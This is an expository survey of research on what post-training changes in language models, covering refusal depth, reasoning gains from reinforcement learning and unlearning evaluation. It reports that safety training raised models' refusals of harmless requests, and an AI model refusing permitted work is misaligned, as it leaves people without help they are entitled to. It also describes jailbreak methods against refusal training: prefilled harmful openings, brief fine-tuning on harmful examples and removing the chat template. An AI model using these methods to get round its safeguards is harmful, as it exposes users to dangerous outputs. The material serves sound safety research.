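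Some of the programs that raise a base model's score are very short. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, and a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations. The best scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, needed slightly over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

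The results also show what ordinary post-training contributes. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, the researchers needed about 5 million bits to get the best GSM8K score they could reach from the pretrained model. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made almost no difference. Post-training had therefore made an ability much easier to reach, which is what the hypothesis predicts. (Both the GSM8K and IFEval training data were part of the models' post-training, so some of this may be specific to those benchmarks.)

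A program's length does not predict how much it changes the next-token distribution, because a 545-byte prompt can change the distribution at every position, and a megabyte of new weights could change it at very few.

### Refusals and the first few tokens

The effect of refusal training is easier to see because refusals usually open with recognisable phrases. Qi and colleagues tested models on 330 harmful instructions and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The tuned version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

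Qi and colleagues tested how far into an answer the training had an effect. They needed text that the aligned models wouldn't write, so they took harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They scored these answers under both the aligned and the base models, computing the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on, where the aligned model's predictions were much like the base model's. Consistent with this, when they had aligned models continue the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

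They also ran the reverse experiment on base models that had no refusal training. They forced the opening words of the reply, let the base model write the rest and had GPT-4 judge whether the output was harmful.

| Forced opening | Harmful outputs, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful outputs, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
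| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model can evidently continue a refusal without further training, so refusal training can get most of its effect by changing the opening of the response. Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods encourage this. People who write example responses don't normally start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it gets hardly any feedback on what to do after one.

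Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the gradient, the quantity that tells the training algorithm how to adjust the weights. Suppose the training text's next token is v and the model gives it probability P(v). The loss at that position is −log P(v), and its derivative with respect to v's logit is

−(1 − P(v)).

If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the derivative of the loss with respect to that word's logit is −0.99, so training strongly raises the word's probability. Near the end of "I cannot help with that", the next word may already have a probability of 0.99. The derivative is then −0.01, so training on that word has little effect.

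Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε at all positions beyond some point, then the gradient of the next-token probabilities there is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant that depends on the model. This applies to harmful answers as well as refusals, so where the base model gives the next token of a harmful answer a probability close to 1, a small change to the weights hardly affects its prediction, whatever the reason for the change.

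Real models meet the condition only loosely. The researchers scored 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers with the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions, to a level they describe as around 0.5. When ε is 0.5, the bound is C, which rules out nothing, and the derivative above is still half its maximum. The theorem also describes only the start of training. It explains why training has a weaker effect at later positions, but not why the change there should be close to zero. The lack of training examples that turn from harm to refusal probably matters at least as much.

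*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also explains the concentration in terms of gradients. It argues that the cause is token position, because early tokens influence every later prediction and signals from later tokens weaken over long contexts.

 

Diffusion language models can fill in the words of a text in any order, which helps to separate the effect of a word's position from the effect of the words already filled in. *A2D* (2025) measured the KL divergence between aligned and unaligned versions of two such models while they filled in text from left to right, in order of confidence, or at random. In every case the divergence was high in the first steps and soon faded. With random order, the first words filled in can be anywhere in the text, so the divergence seems to depend on how much of the answer is already filled in.

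### The margin at the first token

If the opening of a reply matters this much, an evaluator can measure how much more likely a refusal is than compliance there. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) define the refusal-affirmation logit gap as the highest logit of any refusal token minus the highest logit of any affirmative token, at the first step of the reply. Because both logits come from the same distribution, the gap equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. A gap of 3 means the top refusal token is about 20 times as likely as the top affirmative one.

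Alignment widened the log-probability gap between refusal and affirmative tokens on 97.5% to 99.8% of toxic prompts in three model families. Li and Liu nevertheless conclude that the gap can be small, because minor changes to a prompt's wording could close it. The gap also depends on the sampling temperature. With a gap of 7 at temperature 1, the affirmative token comes up about once for every 1,100 refusal tokens. A temperature of 2 halves the gap to 3.5 and raises the rate to about once for every 33.

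The gap takes little compute to calculate, but it compares only one refusal token with one compliance token at a single position. An opening like "That" or "There" may lead to either a refusal or a compliant answer. The gap suits models that comply or refuse in their first words. A model that reasons before it answers, or that gives a partial answer as GPT-5 can, may start with the same token whatever it goes on to do.

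### Training that moves the change

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This increased the divergence between the aligned and base models at later tokens in harmful answers, and often made the model more robust against common attacks. Several newer methods also produce changes at later positions.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that alignment lowered the log-probability of tokens in unsafe answers by an average of 3.3 nats with the baseline training and 9.0 nats with the new method, across positions 20 to 100 and several models. These drops made the tokens about 27 and 8,000 times less likely, respectively, in geometric mean. The models also did better when they had to continue from a harmful opening. Unlike KL, the change in log-probability shows directly that the unsafe tokens became less likely.

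In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to assess in writing whether a request is harmful before answering. The KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the responses in a safety dataset and was very low in a general one. At 7 billion parameters, the share of safe responses to a set of harmful requests rose from 52% to 99%. But the training rewarded several things, including the written assessment. That added text would keep the divergence high even if it had no effect on the final answer.

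Other researchers have deliberately limited these changes. *SafeSteer* (2026) computes its training loss only over a small set of safety-related tokens, to preserve the model's other abilities. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) picks out the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between an aligned model and its base model on harmful questions, and restricts how far later fine-tuning can move their probabilities. Protecting these tokens is useful because fine-tuning can quickly remove refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful examples, a few steps undid most of its refusals, and the largest shifts were again at the start of the reply.

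*ShallowDefend* keeps the safety decision in a short span but makes it explicit. The model first assesses the user's intent, then writes COMPLY or REFUSE, then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision at the end of a conversation. Averaged over five multi-turn tests, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Both models also refused harmless requests more often, with the rate on one test rising from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

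The paper reports that the divergence due to training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then gradually vanishes. However, all the models scored the original model's reply, which contains no assessment or decision. The researchers marked the decision at the position where it usually falls in the trained model's own replies, so the peak shows a change at that distance from the start of the reply, not at an actual decision.

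Direct interventions are better evidence. Replacing the decision with REFUSE made even the untrained model give only safe replies. Replacing it with COMPLY made the untrained model much less safe, while the trained models stayed much safer than it. So the decision controls the reply, but training also changed how the model behaves after the decision.

### Does more divergence later mean more robustness?

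High KL at later positions doesn't by itself show that a model is safer. For example, a model that learned to write all its harmful answers in French would have a very high KL throughout and be no safer. Qi and colleagues' results and the curriculum study do support a connection between the two, since training that increased its effect on later tokens also made models harder to push into giving harmful answers.

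Ordinary safety training has a milder form of the same problem. *EOPSA* (2026) categorised the tokens at which a model and its safer teacher differed most. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of them and accounted for 48.3% of the KL. The rest of the KL came from function words and other stylistic differences. A method could double its KL at later positions by changing only these stylistic tokens.

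A small divergence can also have a large effect on the model's output. Suppose the base model has a 0.00001 probability of starting a refusal at every position in a harmful answer, and training raises this to 0.01. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence from the aligned model to the base model is only about 0.06 nats per position, and a plot of it might make the later positions look almost unchanged. Yet over 100 positions, the aligned model has a 63% chance of starting a refusal. For questions about robustness, the probability of starting a refusal at each position is therefore more useful than the total divergence.

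In *ShallowDefend*, the models resisted harmful conversations well even though their divergence faded later in the reply. When the researchers fixed the decision at REFUSE but supplied the start of a harmful reply after it, the protection lasted for a while in Llama and barely at all in Qwen. Late divergence is therefore relevant to attacks by someone who runs the model and can insert text into its reply, but it is much less informative about attacks by users who can only send messages.

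Refusals can be shallow in depending on the prompt's formatting, as well as in how far they extend into the reply. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, removed the chat template, the standard markers that surround a user's message, and left the request unchanged. Aligned models then gave safe answers less often on every benchmark tested. During reinforcement learning, the models seemed to rely first on the template and later on alarming words, which led them to refuse harmless requests. An evaluator who measures KL only with the template could find a large change at every position and miss that it depends on the formatting.

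Finally, a model can represent more internally than its output distribution shows. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and examined the model's internal state there. A linear classifier could use that state to tell harmful content from harmless, and the distinction became easier further into the answer. The state at ordinary tokens of the answer gave a much weaker signal. KL late in an answer can therefore be low even when the model represents the harm internally, if that representation has little influence on the next token.

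### The case against "superficial"

The experiments with forced openings don't prove that refusal training adds very little, although they are often taken as proof. In those experiments, the researchers chose which requests should get a refusal, and the base model only had to continue it. The base model would presumably continue "I apologize, but I cannot" after a harmless question too. An aligned model has to decide whether to refuse, so the probability of its first token must depend on the meaning of the whole request. That can take a good deal of computation even if only one word of the output changes, so the number of changed tokens doesn't measure how deep the decision goes. Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that much of the necessary information is already in the base model's internal state, while Liu and colleagues' findings suggest that training sometimes teaches the model to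 rely on cruder cues.

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis also point to performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert, who found that scores on many tasks keep improving well beyond a small number of training examples. The definition used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues allows for this by setting a target score, because a short program may reach a good score while an excellent score may require a much longer program. In their experiments, the best GSM8K score for the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 was 58.4% starting from the pretrained model and 82.8% after post-training. Either post-training added something that the shorter adaptations couldn't, or the researchers had not found the right program.

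The evidence that tuning changes models only superficially is strongest for style and the wording of refusals, where Lin and colleagues found most of their shifted tokens. It is weaker for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and aligned models lies in a narrow band of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may not be as superficial. Counting shifted tokens can't show whether a change in reasoning is superficial, because a few changed tokens can account for a gain in reasoning, as *Sparse but Critical* found after reinforcement learning.

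## What reinforcement learning for reasoning changes, and why few changes can matter

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can multiply a model's score on competition mathematics while leaving most of its next-token distributions nearly unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* measured both effects in the same models, then swapped single tokens between the models to find which changes produced the gain.

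The main base model in the study is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers compared it with two trained versions, one made with a method called SimpleRL and one with DAPO. Both methods build on GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to the same problem and a program gives each answer a reward R. Training then raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in an answer according to the answer's advantage,

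A = (R − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. All tokens in an answer share its advantage, so the formula doesn't single out the tokens that made the answer right. GRPO usually adds a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, and it limits how much one update can change a token's probability. DAPO drops the penalty and allows larger increases in token probability, which leaves the model freer to change.

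### Most positions barely change

The test problems came from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem, and the researchers computed the JS divergence between the trained and base models at each position in those answers. On AIME 2024, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest near the start of an answer and rose slightly towards the end, but individual answers had isolated spikes throughout. The token at a position predicted the spikes poorly. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at highly divergent positions, but divergence was low at most of its occurrences.

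Supervised fine-tuning changed the model far more than reinforcement learning did. When the researchers trained the same base model to imitate 42,000 worked answers, it diverged from the original at many more positions, throughout the answer. They also compared the weights after equal amounts of data and equal numbers of training steps. The total change, divided by the combined size of the old and new weights, was 0.35% for supervised fine-tuning and 0.14% for reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.94% and 0.14%.

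This difference may come from the training text as much as from the method. The worked answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a different company's model, whereas RLVR trains a model on answers it wrote itself. A second paper by the same team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), shows that DAPO's gradient contains the same factor, 1 − P(v), that weakens supervised fine-tuning on likely tokens, so the factor can't explain the difference by itself. But a model's own samples consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, while another model's text contains more low-probability tokens. These rare tokens still matter, since performance dropped substantially when the team used top-p sampling at 0.95 to exclude them from the training answers.

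### Swapping tokens between models

To test whether the few divergent positions caused the gain, the researchers first had the base model write the answers. Before each token, both models computed next-token distributions from the text so far. If the JS divergence between the two distributions exceeded a threshold (0.03 for SimpleRL on AIME 2024), the trained model supplied that token instead. After a set number of these swaps, the base model finished the answer alone. The researchers varied this number and plotted accuracy against it.

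They then exchanged the roles. The trained model wrote the answers, and the base model supplied tokens at the divergent positions.

The two models can draw the same token even where their distributions differ. In the SimpleRL test on AIME 2024, the trained model supplied about 75 tokens per answer, and about 38 of them differed from what the base model had drawn. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

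| Trained model and test | Tokens inserted | Changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | trained into base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | base into trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | trained into base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | base into trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
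| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | trained into base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | base into trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | trained into base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | base into trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Some recovery is inevitable, because with a threshold of zero the trained model would in effect write the whole answer, but it takes surprisingly few tokens. Position also matters, since replacing tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly. No single token was decisive, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps.

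In the reverse swaps, about 29 substitutes from the base model per answer erased SimpleRL's entire gain, even though most were sensible continuations that a reader might consider interchangeable with the originals. The model continues from each substitute, so a harmless-looking word can lead to a different solution.

### What happens at a divergent position

At about 30% of positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was already the base model's top token, and training had only made it more likely, as in Change A of the five-token example. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of these positions for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. RLVR is therefore shallow in that it changes few positions and mostly promotes tokens that were already likely.

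Reinforcement learning sometimes promotes tokens that the base model was very unlikely to produce, and these exceptions may be important. Under DAPO, about 5% of the top tokens at divergent positions had a base probability below 0.01, while under SimpleRL almost none did. In an answer with 300 divergent positions, 5% would be 15 tokens, and the base model would produce all 15 less than once in 10^30 attempts. *Sparse but Critical* notes that the DAPO model, which makes more of these promotions, is the stronger of the two.

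JS divergence measures how much two distributions differ, but not which tokens have become more likely. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* therefore tested a replacement rule based on the log-ratio of the two models' token probabilities. The base model samples a token, and the trained model replaces it if training has made that token much less likely. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way matched the trained model's accuracy. Rules based on KL divergence needed clearly more replacements, and rules based on the base model's entropy needed more still. The log-ratio rule probably needs fewer replacements partly because it keeps the base model's token when the trained model also favours it.

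### Why a low average proves little

If 2% of SimpleRL's positions had the maximum JS divergence of 0.69 nats and the rest had zero, the average would be only 0.014 nats, even though the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had tripled.

Even counting divergent positions can miss a large change in success rate. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, and the base model makes each one correctly with probability 0.78. It then solves the problem 8% of the time (0.78^10). If training raises each probability to 0.87, the success rate rises to 25%. The JS divergence at each choice is only about 0.007 nats, far below the 0.1 threshold, and the average over a 1,000-token answer is about 0.00007. The most likely token is the same at every position, so greedy decoding would produce identical text before and after training.

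Real gains must be more concentrated than this, because swapping tokens at divergent positions recovers them. But the arithmetic shows that a low mean divergence doesn't imply unchanged behaviour. An evaluator also has to measure how often the behaviour occurs, or change the tokens and observe the effect.

### How much the opening explains

Some base models can match the accuracy of their trained versions when the first two tokens of their answers are fixed. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) started Olmo-3-7B's answers with a token consisting of a full stop and two line breaks, followed by the token "Okay", and let the base model write the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. In the researchers' own training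 run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the KL divergence between the base and trained models was small after the first two positions.

The cue works because of the model's earlier training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's later pretraining data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of those data and retrained the model. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the cue rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, and the probability of "Okay" after the full stop and line breaks fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. But the model still reasoned when the researchers supplied "Okay" themselves, with an accuracy of 38.3%, so the low probability showed only that the model would almost never start that way on its own.

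Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the opening had a smaller effect. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, gave 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Using the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, gave 18.4%. A control that began with "Alright" but used the base model's own top token at those positions gave 14.7%, so most of the benefit after the opening came from the trained model's choices and not from avoiding random draws.

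Those choices are hard to imitate with a rule. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but forcing "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In successful answers to problems the base model had failed, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

Wang and colleagues used different models from Zhang and colleagues and allowed longer answers (nearly 32,000 tokens, compared with 8,192). These differences may explain why the opening mattered more in Wang and colleagues' tests.

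### Evidence that reasoning goes deeper

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* argues that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following because models with and without reasoning training keep disagreeing throughout an answer. It compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with 1.5-billion-parameter models that had no reasoning training. Their top tokens differed at about 20% of positions after the opening, and the share rose to about 30% later in the answer. For an instruction-tuned model and its base, the share fell and stayed low. The reasoning model's disagreements with the smaller models clustered at the starts of sentences, where it wrote words like "Wait" and "Alternatively".

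Model size doesn't seem to be the main cause of the persistent disagreement, because a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the large model much better from the start. However, the large model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The disagreement therefore fits the broad changes that *Sparse but Critical* found after supervised fine-tuning, and is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

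Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason for caution in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*. They had a base model with 0.6 billion parameters write the answers, while a reasoning model with 8 billion supplied tokens where the two strongly disagreed. Supplying about 4% of tokens this way worked better than supplying 25% at random positions or the first 25%. With 13%, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 52.4%. A reasoning-trained version of the small model scored only 43.4%, so the large model presumably contributed some of its own mathematical ability. Successful swapping therefore shows that a few tokens account for the difference between two models, but not that the weaker model could have produced those tokens itself.

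### Eliciting abilities or creating them

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Li and Liu (2026), who are not the Li and Liu of *Logit-Gap Steering*, define the two cases in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Training elicits an ability if the model could already produce the behaviour within practical limits on sampling and search, and creates one if it brings a new behaviour within those limits.

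A definition of what a model can solve has to limit the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as the problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. But the softmax gives every text a nonzero probability, so a model that samples from its full distribution would eventually write a correct solution to almost any problem that has one. Training could therefore hardly expand the boundary under this definition.

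Reweighting alone can produce what looks like a new ability. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, the best possible distribution over answers y is

q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(R(y)/β),

where p is the base model's distribution. Suppose the base model uses a correct method with probability 0.001 and a popular wrong one with probability 0.5, and the rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 0.5, the wrong method is still about 68 times as likely as the correct one after training. With β at 0.1, the correct method is about 44 times as likely as the wrong one. (DAPO has no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.)

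The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If training only reweights, the base model should catch up as k grows. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained model led by 9.5 percentage points with one attempt, but both models scored about 61% with 256 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, found that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong under greedy decoding and right after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, which is less impressive given that its average success rate on them was already 23.5% per sample.

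Training can also make a useful change even when the base and trained models score the same at large k, where each model gets many attempts per problem. Zhang and colleagues had the base model write the answers and used the trained model only for tokens where the two models differed. This combination solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model alone, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's answers are less varied, so extra attempts help it less.

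Other studies do report new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a base model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, while some previously solvable problems became unsolvable. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end.

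GRPO's formula suggests why such gains are hard to get. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) avoided this with a teacher-guided curriculum on 128 problems that the base model couldn't solve. The trained model did better on AIME at every k up to 256. The length of training may matter too. Du and colleagues found that short training mostly taught a small model to present its answers in the required format, but 2,000 more steps raised its accuracy, ignoring format, from 30% to 41%. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), attributes much of the conflict between studies to differences in base model, task and training length.

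This evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. Creating new abilities is more plausible when training supplies successes that the model would rarely find alone. However, sampling can't precisely distinguish the two. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row, so if training raises its success rate to one in 100, the problem may appear newly solvable. The probability that the base model assigns to a known solution is a lower bound on its chance of solving the problem, but usually a very loose one, because a correct solution can take so many forms.

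## Whether unlearning removes an answer or only lowers its probability

Developers use unlearning when someone asks them to delete personal data, a copyright holder objects to part of the training text, or a model could give dangerous instructions. They usually check the result by asking the model about the targeted material and seeing whether it still answers, but this can't show whether the answer was removed or only made less likely.

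### What greedy decoding misses

Suppose a model gives the forgotten answer with probability 0.02 and another answer with a higher probability. Greedy decoding will never return the forgotten answer, but a user who samples 64 times has a 73% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98^64).

When S of n sampled answers leak, Scholten and colleagues' upper limit on the leak rate, at confidence 1 − α, is

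B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S),

which is the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with those two parameters. For 4 leaks in 200 samples, the limit at 95% confidence is about 4.5%. For graded scores, such as the share of the true answer's words that a reply contains, they take the share of replies above a chosen score and add a margin of √(ln(1/α)/2n). The margin is valid for every choice of score at once, which makes it wide. With 1,024 samples it is 3.8%, whereas the limit for yes-or-no leaks would be 0.3% if none occurred.

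They tried the yes-or-no limit on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy answers suggested that nothing was left. Sampling turned up correct answers, and the limit exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. (That doesn't mean a leak rate above 10%. With only 28 samples the limit would be that high even if no answer leaked.)

*Leak@k* asks instead how bad the worst of k answers is likely to be. If S₁ to S_k are the scores of k sampled answers, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one, then

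leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)].

An evaluator could draw k answers and record the highest score, but this estimate is noisy. The paper draws 200 answers to each question and averages the highest score over every possible set of k among them. When scores are only 0 or 1 and c of n answers leak, the average is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 4 leaks in 200 answers and k = 64, this gives 0.79. The true value for a leak rate of 2% is 0.73, and the estimates do average 0.73 over many batches of 200, because some batches contain fewer than four leaks and some contain more.

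A leak often depends on one early token. In a test on news articles, a model had been trained to forget that a driving test costs £45.50. Averaged over the two leaks in 500 samples, the probability of the first digit after the pound sign was only 0.18, but once the model had written the first digits, the probability of the last one was 0.86. Unlearning had lowered the probability of starting the answer much more than that of finishing it. Refusal training similarly changes mainly the opening of a reply.

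This also explains why the top-p setting affected leaks more than temperature did. When p is 0.2, a top token with a probability of at least 0.2 is the only one that can be sampled, so sampling is close to greedy decoding. In *Leak@k*'s tests at a temperature of 1, leaks hardly increased with the number of samples when p was 0.2, but increased steeply when p was 1.

The score on the news articles, which come from the MUSE benchmark, was the share of the true answer's words that appeared in the reply. A Llama 2 model trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common unlearning method, scored 0.23 with one sample and 0.94 with 128. The original model scored 0.38 and 0.97.

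The results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, are harder to interpret. *Leak@k* used the biology questions and found that, for a model unlearned with a method called RMU, the chance of at least one correct choice rose with the number of samples. But a model that guessed at random among four options would go from 25% with one sample to 90% with eight. The same model's free-form answers, judged by another AI model, are better evidence, and leaks in them also increased when sampling was highly random. An NPO model stayed at 26% throughout and leaked nothing, but it no longer answered properly. Its free-form answers were often gibberish, and when the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that option 94% of the time.

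### Zero leaks, or as many as a retrained model?

The most detailed results are for *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark's training data, and researchers can retrain a model without the data on some of them to use as a reference. In *Leak@k*'s tests, the forget set covered 20 authors, and a separate model judged whether each answer implied the true one. The "greedy" column gives the share of questions that leaked an answer under greedy decoding, and the other two give leak@1 and leak@128 when sampling from the full distribution.

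| Model | Greedy | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 29.5% | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with entropy term | 25.2% | 24.6% | 76.4% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 8.3% | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | – | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| PMC | – | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| RULE | – | 0.1% | 4.1% |

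The retrained model had no training data about the forgotten authors, yet within 128 samples it gives the "forgotten" answer to 62% of the questions. *Leak@k* treats zero leakage as the goal and ranks its own method, RULE, first. RULE samples answers from the model, finds those that leak, and adds them to the forget set for the next round of training. If the goal is instead to match a retrained model, as Ren and colleagues propose, then RULE and PMC leak far too little, and NPO, which looks poor in the table, is closer to the target than either.

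The same thing happens on MUSE, where one question is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669, and the retrained model gave it in the worst of 64 samples. The remaining training data may contain related articles, but some of these hits must be guesses, and 669 is a plausible replacement for 666. Taking the worst of many samples counts a lucky guess as a leak.

The right target probability for an answer depends on why the developer wants the model to forget it. A correct guess at a password or at instructions for a weapon does as much harm as a remembered answer, so a target of zero is reasonable. For personal data, the usual goal is to match a model retrained without that data, including its chance of guessing correctly.

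Greedy decoding also distorts the comparison with the retrained model, making NPO look more than twice as leaky (19.0% against 8.3%). With one sampled answer, the two are fairly close (20.6% against 16.9%). NPO's averages are similar under the two kinds of decoding, but the results for individual questions differ a lot. Where its greedy answer was safe, 10.7% of its sampled answers leaked, and where its greedy answer leaked, only 62.4% of its sampled answers did.

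Scholten and colleagues introduced the entropy term in the table to reduce leaks under sampling. For forgotten questions, it concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers, so sampled answers vary less. They found that this reduced leaks, but in the table's results it made NPO slightly worse. Concentrating the distribution helps only if the most likely answer doesn't leak the information, and it doesn't remove any knowledge from the model.

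### The probability scores in TOFU

TOFU has its own measure based on probabilities, and researchers still use it: *TULIP* (2026), for example, reports it for a new unlearning method. For each question q, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase ã of the true answer and five false answers â in the same style. The truth ratio compares them by teacher-forced scoring:

R = average over false answers of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|).

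Here |â| is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent turns the probability of a text into an average probability per token, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If the paraphrase averages 0.6 per token and the false answers average 0.3, R is 0.5. A model with no preference for the truth has an R near 1. The measure uses a paraphrase because a model trained on one wording may assign that wording an inflated probability.

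TOFU compares the unlearned model's truth ratios over the whole forget set with those of a retrained model, rather than with 1, because even a model that was never trained on facts about the author gives some false answers a higher probability than others. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. A high value means that the test found no clear difference.

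The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. If the largest gap is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 with 40 questions, as in TOFU's smallest forget set, and about 0.0000002 with 400, as in its largest. A model can therefore pass the test on the small set and fail badly on the large one, even if unlearning worked equally well on both.

The score also depends on which wording of the answer is tested. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) unlearned 1% of TOFU from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forgotten text less likely. They report the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best score. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited forgotten answers word for word. When they used the original answers instead of the paraphrases,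 the score was −31.05. A score of −5.03 still fails by the usual standards of the test, but a researcher who looked only at the improvement would have thought the method was working.

The ratio also cancels any change that true and false answers share. If unlearning makes all six answers a million times less likely per token, R stays the same.

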